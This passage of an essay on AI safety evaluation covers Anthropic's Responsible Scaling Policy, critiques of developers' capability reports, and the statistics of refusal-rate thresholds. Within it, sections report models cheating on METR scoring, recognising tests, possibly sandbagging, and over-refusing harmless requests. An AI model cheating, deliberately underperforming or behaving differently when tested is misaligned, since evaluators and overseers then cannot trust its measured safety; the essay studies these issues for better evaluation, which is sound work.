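Anthropic had begun moving away from binding tests before the Sonnet 4.5 card. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

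The same revision dropped a fixed sixfold buffer, which had worked like a guard band, because Anthropic thought evaluation science was too immature to determine the right size. The revision also turned the old threshold for a model's ability to survive and copy itself online into a checkpoint that prompts more evaluation. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the red lines had become more ambiguous because employees would now design and run the evaluations themselves.

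Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026. For each capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" about the risk, but it does not list the tests that would show whether a model has crossed the threshold. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if its competitors do not. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds and whether the benefits justify the risks.

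Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

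This experience supports the case for judgement, but relying on judgement makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, but it acknowledged that its own uncertainty made its public case weak. A number that everyone had agreed on beforehand might have been more persuasive, even if it measured the danger poorly.

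Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board. The board has to approve the Risk Report only if the case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

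### Twice the pace of progress

The new policy still contains at least one numerical threshold. For AI systems that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic set it at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Anthropic has judged its models against a threshold of this kind several times. In July 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, partly because the model's research abilities were comparable to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that Anthropic's internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Anthropic also judged the model far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers.

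No test directly measures the 2× threshold, though it looks as definite as a 5% answer rate. Someone has to decide what counts as progress, how long the acceleration must last to count as sustained, and how much of it is due to AI. The last is especially difficult because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without its models. The company has to estimate that speed, and the verdict depends on the estimate. Suppose that progress is 2.4 times as fast as in the baseline period. If more staff and computing power would have made it 1.5 times as fast anyway, AI contributed a factor of 1.6, and the model is below the threshold. If they would have made it only 1.2 times as fast, AI contributed a factor of 2, and the model reaches the threshold.

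The wording also differs between the February policy and the September card. The policy's criterion was what a model could do, while the card describes an acceleration that Anthropic would already have observed. A sustained doubling takes time to show up, so a new model could have the ability before there is any sustained acceleration to measure. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 26 May, so the criterion may have changed between the two documents.

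METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, asked separately whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model (METR, 2026). It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic said the results of external testing were consistent with its conclusion.

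That is useful support, but METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not set out to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's card, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that a model about as capable as Mythos 5 should get the same verdict. But he complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated", that Anthropic was relying on "vibes" and that he saw no sign of a fix. Comparison with an earlier model is only as reliable as the evidence about that model, and it can hide gradual change. If each of ten models is 5% more capable than the one before, no single step will look large, but the last model will be 63% more capable than the starting point.

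The same threshold also affects who checks the judgement. Anthropic promises a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits significant information from the public version. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic determines that it could double the pace of progress. An optimistic reading of the evidence could therefore keep the model below the threshold and remove the requirement for external review of that reading. Anthropic has said it is running pilot reviews before the policy requires them.

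### Results without reasons

A written argument is better than a number only if it explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who also criticised xAI's thresholds, complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually gave test results in their reports on dangerous capabilities and then declared their models safe enough, without explaining why the results supported that conclusion.

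OpenAI reported that its o3 model was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The model matched or beat human experts on several of the tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it was still below the threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the results to human performance or saying what score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones mattered to the decision.

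Ho and Berg found a similar problem in a trial that measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, which would be 125%. That threshold might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accepted that companies have to withhold some details for security reasons, but the range is unlikely to help an attacker.

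Stein-Perlman also argued that poor elicitation made many of the scores too low. On one AI research test, Google DeepMind first gave its model a single attempt and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

Another problem with discretion is that a developer can reinterpret a threshold after seeing the result. Stein-Perlman noted that, in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had described one biology benchmark as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, Anthropic did not repeat this and said only that its new models were below the threshold. He allowed that companies might have good unpublished reasons for some such changes.

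The Sonnet 4.5 card gives another example, from six short tasks in computational biology. Outside partners had helped Anthropic set a lower and an upper threshold, and an average score below the lower one was evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic found the model clearly below the lower threshold on three tasks. For two others, it reported only that the average was below the upper threshold. It still concluded that the model remained "well below" its thresholds for ruling out the danger. It did note, as a reason to discount some high scores, that models could find answers in the published literature instead of working them out.

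A developer may have to drop a broken test, but it can limit the room for abuse by announcing the replacement test and its threshold before testing the next model. It can also report the result for the model it has already tested under both the old and the new rule. Stein-Perlman mainly wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy.

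### Caution without proof

Judgement can also make a developer more careful than its tests require. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Ho and Berg thought the existing tests did not provide strong evidence of this danger, partly because the tests left out physical skills and access to a laboratory. They still concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified", because the evidence made the risk plausible and nobody could exclude it.

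This is a good reply to the claim that weak tests leave a developer with no basis for acting, but it is less clearly an argument against fixed rules. A confidence-bound rule that requires safeguards after an undecided result would have led to the same decision, and a rule that weighs the consequences of errors often would too. A fixed rule would have done worse only if it required proof of danger before the developer had to act.

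Critics of the process have also accepted some of its decisions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release that model with the safeguards it chose, but that the company's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Good decisions about models that are still some way from dangerous capabilities don't show that the same process would catch a model that has reached them. As models get closer, informed people are more likely to disagree about the evidence, and the company loses more by holding a model back.

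### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

The case for judgement is stronger if a company fixes in advance who will judge, by what standard and with what consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for these commitments in the safety policies of twelve AI companies, scoring each policy on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

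Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues would prefer companies to state a probability and severity of harm and link them to pairs of thresholds. If a measure of the danger reaches one value, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another, and if it can't, the company pauses. This defined duty leaves the company less discretion than "closer scrutiny" does.

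The policies were also vague about decisions. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some policies had become weaker over time, and unless a company logs and explains its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the policies are more useful for the companies' own development than for holding them to account.

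The criteria behind these low scores come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that scoring involves subjective judgement. They assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and recorded whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Even so, much of the vagueness is avoidable today, because a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

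Vague commitments may also protect developers legally. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be much harder to prove against a company that promises an overall judgement, as xAI now does, than against one that promises an answer rate below 5%, which the state could check.

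## What a confidence interval covers and what it leaves out

A regulator checking a promised answer rate of "below 5%" would look at the measured rate and the interval around it. In the invented test, with 14 answers in 400 prompts, the exact 95% upper bound was 5.4%. That bound accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, assuming that the prompts were drawn independently from the pool and that the grader made no mistakes. If related prompts or grading errors can shift the result by several points, a rule based on the 5.4% bound is less strict than it appears.

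### Fixed questions or a wider population

The width of a confidence interval depends first on which quantity is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as NIST AI 800-3, formally defines benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a test's fixed questions, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of both vary from one attempt to the next, and estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions the test includes.

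Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes these two sources of variation as a sum. If $x_i$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $i$, and each of $n$ prompts gets one attempt, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x_i)+\text{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{n}.$$

$\text{Var}(x_i)$ is the between-question variance, which is large when the model behaves very differently on some prompts than on others. The other term is the within-question variance, which is large when the model behaves inconsistently on the same prompt.

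In the version of the invented test where the model always answers 12 prompts, answers another 4 half the time and always refuses the other 384, the between-question variance is about 0.031 and the within-question variance is 0.0025. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over repeated tests. It is therefore 0.25 percentage points if the threshold applies to those 400 prompts, and 0.92 points if it applies to the pool they were drawn from.

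Repeating each prompt $K$ times divides only the within-question variance by $K$. Here, even unlimited repetition would reduce the pool's standard error only from 0.92 points to 0.88. Repetition helps more when the model is inconsistent. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third. Six attempts cut it by five ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

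Tasks with the same average score can differ in how much performance varies within and between questions. NIST compared two tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. "Penguins in a Table" contains word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each task. The models were more consistent on each individual question in "Penguins in a Table" than in "Formal Fallacies", but their performance varied more from question to question.

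In a refusal test, the protection a score implies depends on whether failures are random or consistent. If a model answers each prompt 3.5% of the time, a user who tries any prompt ten times has a 30% chance of getting an answer. The model with 12 fixed weak spots and 4 uncertain ones has the same average score, but ten attempts per prompt would raise the share answered only to about 4%. The developer can also find and repair consistent failures, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out for AI agents.

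A model's temperature setting controls how random its responses are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove within-question variance, because doing so can also change the average score. For example, if each response in a refusal test were a single choice between answering and refusing, a model that answers each prompt 3.5% of the time would always refuse at temperature zero and score 0%. That score would not describe the model the public uses unless the developer releases it at that setting.

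### Mixed models

NIST estimated the variance components with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the probability $p_i$ of a correct answer to question $i$ depends on the model's ability $\theta$ and on how easy the question is:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\theta+b_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

The model is "mixed" because it combines a fixed ability with random question effects $b_i$. Their spread $\tau$ determines how much performance differs between questions. The hierarchical Bayesian models in HiBayES use the same idea, but mixed models usually have no priors.

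Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy close to those of simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The simplest method, a plain average with a standard error calculated from all the questions, gives valid but wider intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy are too wide because they include uncertainty from sampling questions, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

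The extra precision depends on more assumptions. The simple version above assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which may be reasonable for science questions but looks doubtful for a refusal test where the model always refuses 384 prompts and always answers 12. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions. Fitting the statistical model also gives a difficulty estimate for each question, which can reveal faulty ones.

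All of these methods treat the questions as a random sample from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical and unseen. Usually a few people wrote the questions, so "similar questions" means the kind those people would write. An interval for generalized accuracy does not extend to queries that a determined attacker would invent.

NIST's other guide, AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft, and its comment period closed on 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University, the draft names the same two sources of variation and warns that an analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format or the conditions in which an agent works. These factors can add random noise or push every result in the same direction.

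### Related prompts

Evaluators often write one scenario and then vary it. If a model answers one version of a question about a toxin, it will probably answer some of the others too, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. The same is true of ten attempts at one prompt. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. If $s_{i,c}$ is the result for prompt $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average and SE is the ordinary standard error, then

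$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

The triple sum covers every pair of prompts in the same cluster. A pair adds to the total when both results are above average or both are below it, and subtracts when one is above and the other below. If the results within clusters are unrelated, the additions and subtractions roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

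For planning, a simpler formula is enough. If every cluster has $m$ prompts and any two results in a cluster have correlation $r$, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)r.$$

Suppose the 400 prompts are 40 scenarios with 10 variants each, and the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.1. The design effect is $1+9\times0.1=1.9$, so the test is about as precise as one with 211 independent prompts. The standard error rises from 0.92 points to about 1.27, and the 95% upper bound for 14 answers rises from 5.4% to about 6.4%. If evaluators ignore the clustering and keep the acceptance number of 12, a model with a true rate of 5% passes about 10% of the time, up from just under 4%.

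The table shows how quickly this gets worse. The bounds in the last column are approximations, calculated with the exact method after dividing both the count and the number of prompts by the design effect.

| Correlation within a scenario | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Most answers allowed in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 108 | 5 |
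| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | none |

Writing more variants is a poor way to recover the lost information. With 40 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1, the test can never be more precise than one with 400 different scenarios and one prompt each, even if the evaluator writes a thousand variants of each of the 40.

An assumed correlation of 0.1 may be too low. Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, so more than 9,000 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, the ratio was 1.88. With ten versions of each problem, this implies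 a correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. Because the effect varies this much between tests, an evaluator has to measure it for each one.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole clusters. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, keeps all related versions of an episode, and any repeated human ratings of it, together when estimating uncertainty.

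### Which intervals keep their promised coverage

The most common confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Its coverage is how often intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, which should be 95% of the time.

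Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at test sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which Albertini and colleagues used for the cargo-deck system with its 42 images, also had less than their nominal coverage in small tests. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to nominal coverage at every size. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval had more than its nominal coverage, so Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

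The normal approximation can lower a 95% interval's actual coverage to 92.5%, and it works worst for scores near zero, where safety tests operate. If a model refuses every prompt, even in a test of only five, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, so a developer using this method could claim certainty.

The next table applies three one-sided 95% bounds to the 5% threshold. The percentage in brackets is the chance that a model with a true rate of exactly 5% passes. This chance should be no more than 5%.

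| Prompts | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 answers (12.9%) | no score passes | no score passes |
| 52 | 0 answers (6.9%) | 0 answers (6.9%) | no score passes |
| 100 | 2 answers (11.8%) | 1 answer (3.7%) | 1 answer (3.7%) |
| 400 | 13 answers (6.1%) | 12 answers (3.6%) | 12 answers (3.6%) |

With 52 prompts, the Wilson bound passes too many models at the threshold, even though its coverage was good in the simulations. Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over all true rates from 0 to 100%, and that average can be good even when coverage is too low at the one rate that a release rule depends on. The exact bound's coverage is never too low if the prompts are independent. Its conservatism is much less of a drawback for a regulator who wants a guaranteed limit on false passes than for a researcher who wants an efficient estimate.

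All three assume that the questions are independent. In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster of questions its own success rate. The ordinary normal interval again had poor coverage in small tests, and so did the version with Miller's clustered standard errors. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. The comparison somewhat favoured this model because its assumptions matched how the data were generated. In additional tests where the prior did not match, Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal methods. With 40 scenarios, a clustered standard error is therefore an improvement on the ordinary one, but it is probably still somewhat too small.

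### When the grader is wrong

A confidence interval shows how much the graded score might vary, and that score includes the grader's mistakes. Adding prompts narrows the interval but doesn't make the grader more accurate.

Let $p$ be the true answer rate and $q$ the rate that the grader reports. The grader's sensitivity $s$ is the share of real answers that it catches. Its specificity $c$ is the share of refusals that it correctly labels as refusals, so its false-alarm rate is $1-c$. Reported answers are either real answers that the grader caught or refusals that it mislabelled:

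$$q=s\,p+(1-c)(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists use in the same form for imperfect medical tests:

$$p=\frac{q-(1-c)}{s-(1-c)}.$$

An automated check that Anthropic uses to monitor conversations provides realistic values. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the Claude model assess the safety of each conversation right after it responded. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are only a rough guide, because the stronger classifier can also be wrong and monitoring differs from grading a refusal test. A grader with these two rates would produce the following results.

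| True answer rate | Rate the grader reports | Share of reported answers that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 72% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 56% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 10% |

At low answer rates, refusals far outnumber answers, so if the grader mistakes even 1% of refusals for answers, those errors can outnumber the real answers. A model that never answers would still score 1% on average and could not reliably meet a threshold of 0.5%. At high answer rates, the answers the grader misses matter more, and the reported rate is too low. Near 5% the two errors happen to cancel almost exactly, but a different grader could easily be off by a percentage point or more.

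In the invented test, the correction lowers the reported 3.5% to about 3.2%. Of the 14 reported answers, roughly 10 would be real and 4 would be false alarms, and the grader would have missed about 3 other real ones.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $s$ and $c$. *Workerville* (2026), a study of AI agents' safety in an organisation, had experts label 100 safe and 100 unsafe records to validate each of its automated judges. This is a careful way to compare a judge with people, but even if a judge makes no mistakes on the 100 safe records, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 3%. False alarms at that rate could account for most of a 3.5% score.

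The standard error of the uncorrected score is 0.9 points. The correction would raise it to about 1.2 points even if the 1% and 78% figures were exact, because it divides by 0.77. If an evaluator estimated those figures from samples of this size, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. Nearly all of this further increase comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Uncertainty about sensitivity adds little because the model gives few real answers for the grader to miss. An evaluator with a low threshold should therefore validate the grader on many more refusals than answers. Testing the model on 4,000 prompts instead of 400 would not remove the uncertainty about false alarms.

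An easier way to deal with false alarms is to have people read all the reported answers, since there are only 14, and discard the mistakes. They would also need to check a sample of the other 386 responses for any that the grader missed.

Human labels and answer keys can also be wrong. Workerville's three experts labelled the records independently and then settled their disagreements together. Princeton University researchers describe how the answer key for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, marked correct solutions as wrong, which made agents look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, the agents' measured ability to predict their own success improved in almost every case.

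### How to score a run in which the model cheated

Some results are ambiguous even when the grader knows exactly what happened. METR's June 2026 estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, are an extreme case. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

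An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. The first choice gives the lowest estimate and the second the highest. Counting the run as a failure is literally accurate, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring has not done the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and finding the flaw may itself take skill. An evaluator who leaves the run out assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated resemble the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly on hard tasks.

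A confidence interval around any one of these estimates does not include uncertainty about the scoring choice. If a plan required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, the scoring choice would determine whether the model needed them. If the threshold were 10 hours, all three estimates would exceed it.

The direction of the claim can settle some of these cases. A developer who wants to show that a capability is absent should use the highest defensible estimate, and an evaluator who wants to show that it is present should use the lowest. If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the result is undecided, as it is when a confidence interval includes the threshold. The plan should fix how cheating is scored before the test, because the scoring can change the estimate by a factor of more than 20 and could otherwise be chosen afterwards to get a preferred result.

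### Weak elicitation and behaviour under test

A confidence interval also leaves out error from weak elicitation. In the Google DeepMind example from Stein-Perlman's 2025 critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, extra attempts raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72. A standard interval around the lower score would have shown only how precisely the company had measured single-attempt performance.

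Poor elicitation resembles a grader with low sensitivity. If the test setup lets the model succeed only half as often as it could, the evaluator should double the measured rate. For a model that failed a task 20 times in a row, the upper bound would rise from about 14% to about 28%. But while evaluators can compare a grader with human experts, they have no perfectly elicited model to compare with the one they tested, so they can only keep improving the elicitation and see whether the score keeps rising.

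The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. They could also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability, either on instruction or on their own. A model that sandbags can fail 4,000 tasks as easily as 40, so a larger test would only narrow the confidence interval around a score that is too low.

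A model's awareness of being tested may make its behavior look either better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports one study in which models that did a lot of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the evaluation itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and suggests that a model's assumptions about what is being tested may help explain it.

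In the same study, models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A test like this may be good enough to rank models or show whether a new version has improved, but unreliable for deciding whether the failure rate is below 5%, because that decision requires an accurate absolute rate.

### Tests that miss the danger

A score can be meaningless if the test measures the wrong thing, even when the model behaves naturally and the grader is perfect. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes treating an AI safety evaluation like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In an example from cell biology, treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated cells. A paper might claim that the treatment suppresses the protein's production, but the treatment could instead make the protein break down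 faster.

Construct validity is how well a measure matches what it is supposed to represent. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) makes the general point that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every question on the subject would do very well on a refusal test but would fail to direct people in a crisis to human help.

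The 5% threshold rewards a model for refusing, even when a doctor asks an ordinary question about a dangerous drug. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. A plan would then need a second threshold, for wrongful refusals, with its own test and interval.

Tests that use single prompts can also miss a danger that develops over a conversation. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study in which models became more likely to acknowledge a simulated user's suicide risk after several disclosures. Even so, 14% of their responses encouraged the user to continue the conversation. Tests of single messages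 and tests of whole conversations measure different quantities, so a narrow confidence interval for one can't be applied to the other.

Anthropic notes that results may also change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on the order of the answer options. An evaluator can run several formats and measure how much the results vary, which reveals part of the bias that a single format would hide, but this doesn't help with a danger that nobody thought to test.

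### Margins, models and separate arguments

A developer who compares the score directly with the threshold can allow for these errors only by setting a stricter limit. A fixed guard band of two points would cover a grader that misses a fifth of the answers, since a true rate of 5% would appear as about 4%. It would not cover an error like the one in the Google DeepMind test. The developer also has to justify its size with evidence about the grader or the prompts, which makes the rule less simple.

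The confidence-bound rule can include any error that the evaluator is able to bound. Suppose people check the grader on 100 real answers and it catches 90. With 97.5% confidence, its sensitivity is at least 82.4%. For 14 reported answers in 400, the upper bound on the reported rate at the same confidence level is 5.8%. The reported rate can't be lower, on average, than the sensitivity times the true rate, so the true rate is at most

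$$\frac{5.8\%}{0.824}\approx7.0\%.$$

Each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined figure holds with at least 95% confidence, whatever the false-alarm rate. However, this approach soon becomes very conservative, because the evaluator has to assume the worst case for every error at once.

A Bayesian evaluator can give each error a probability distribution and average over it, which avoids assuming the worst case for every error at once. The same method can include doubts about the whole test. With the mildly sceptical prior from earlier, the invented model was 25% likely to be safe before the test and 89% likely afterwards. If there is a 10% chance that the test reveals nothing about the model's behaviour in real use, the probability of safety falls to $0.9\times89\%+0.1\times25\%$, or about 83%. If that 10% chance stays the same, extra prompts cannot raise the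 probability above 92.5%, so the model cannot meet a 95% requirement through this test alone. The 10% is hard to justify, and a good score may even be a reason to increase it, since a model that hides its behaviour would also do well.

People who treat the number as one input would argue about such doubts separately, using other evidence. OpenAI combines fixed tests with observations from training and internal use, and with AI auditors that repeatedly change a task to find failures. These methods have different weaknesses, so one may catch a problem that another misses. But monitoring can miss rare failures, and simulated versions of real tasks can still look artificial to the model.

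Such an argument is easier to check if it has a fixed form. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the construct validity of studies as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient. For a grade of reasonable, a study has to define precisely what it measures, distinguish it from similar behaviour and address other explanations, such as memorised answers. A developer using any of the four rules could require this grade before counting a score, and could have someone assign the grade before the test, when nobody knows whether the model will pass.

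## How many trials a threshold demands, and what repeated testing does

Even with sound prompts and a reliable grader, a test may have too few trials to show whether a model meets a threshold. The confidence-bound rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable only if the developer can gather enough evidence. That takes a few hundred prompts for a 5% threshold, but it can take more trials than anyone will run if the failure is rare or the test needs human volunteers.

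### Clean runs and the rule of three

The shortest test that can clear a model is one with no failures at all. A model whose true failure rate $p$ is exactly at the threshold has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of $n$ clean trials. Setting this to at most 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Threshold | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
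| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The rule of three is a shortcut for the middle column. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small $p$ the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, so the number of clean trials required is about $3/p$. This is the earlier $3/n$ bound solved for $n$. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

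A clean-run test is short, but it fails most models that are only moderately safe. A model whose true failure rate is half the threshold passes about 22% of the time in every row of the middle column, because it averages 1.5 failures per test and the test allows none. To pass 90% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 1/28 of the threshold, which is 0.18% for a 5% threshold.

### Planning for a model that deserves to pass

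A developer who expects a few failures needs a larger test that allows some. The planning quantity is power, the probability that the test clears a model whose true rate is a stated distance on the safe side. For a threshold $p_0$ and a true rate $p_1$ below it, the usual approximation is

$$n\approx\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false pass, and $z_\beta$ is 1.282 for 90% power or 0.842 for 80%. The gap between the two rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of trials.

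For a threshold of 5% and a true rate of 2.5%, the formula gives 500 prompts for 90% power. The exact binomial calculation gives 506, with up to 17 answers allowed. A test with 500 prompts has only about 87% power, because its acceptance number is still 16. The acceptance number rises in whole steps, and until it rises, each extra prompt lowers the power by adding a chance to fail without allowing another answer. A planner should therefore pick a size at which the acceptance number has just risen.

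The table shows the operating characteristic of three tests, each with a 5% threshold and 95% confidence.

| True answer rate | 59 prompts (no answers) | 400 prompts (at most 12) | 506 prompts (at most 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 79% | 91% |
| 3% | 17% | 58% | 74% |
| 4% | 9% | 19% | 27% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 6% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

All three tests protect the public about equally well from a model at the threshold. The extra prompts mainly protect the developer from holding back a good model.

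A developer needs far fewer prompts to test a safer model. For 90% power against the same threshold, a model at 1% needs 153 prompts, one at 2% needs 311, one at 3% needs about 830, and one at 4% needs about 3,700. These figures assume unrelated prompts. With the design effect of 1.9 from the earlier example, the 506 prompts become about 960.

Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models. In his example, an evaluator needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. When a single model is compared with a fixed threshold, the terms for the second model drop out because the threshold has no sampling error. Miller also rearranges the formula to find the smallest difference that a test of a given size can reliably detect. If the number of questions is already fixed, the evaluator can use this to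 decide beforehand whether the test is worth running.

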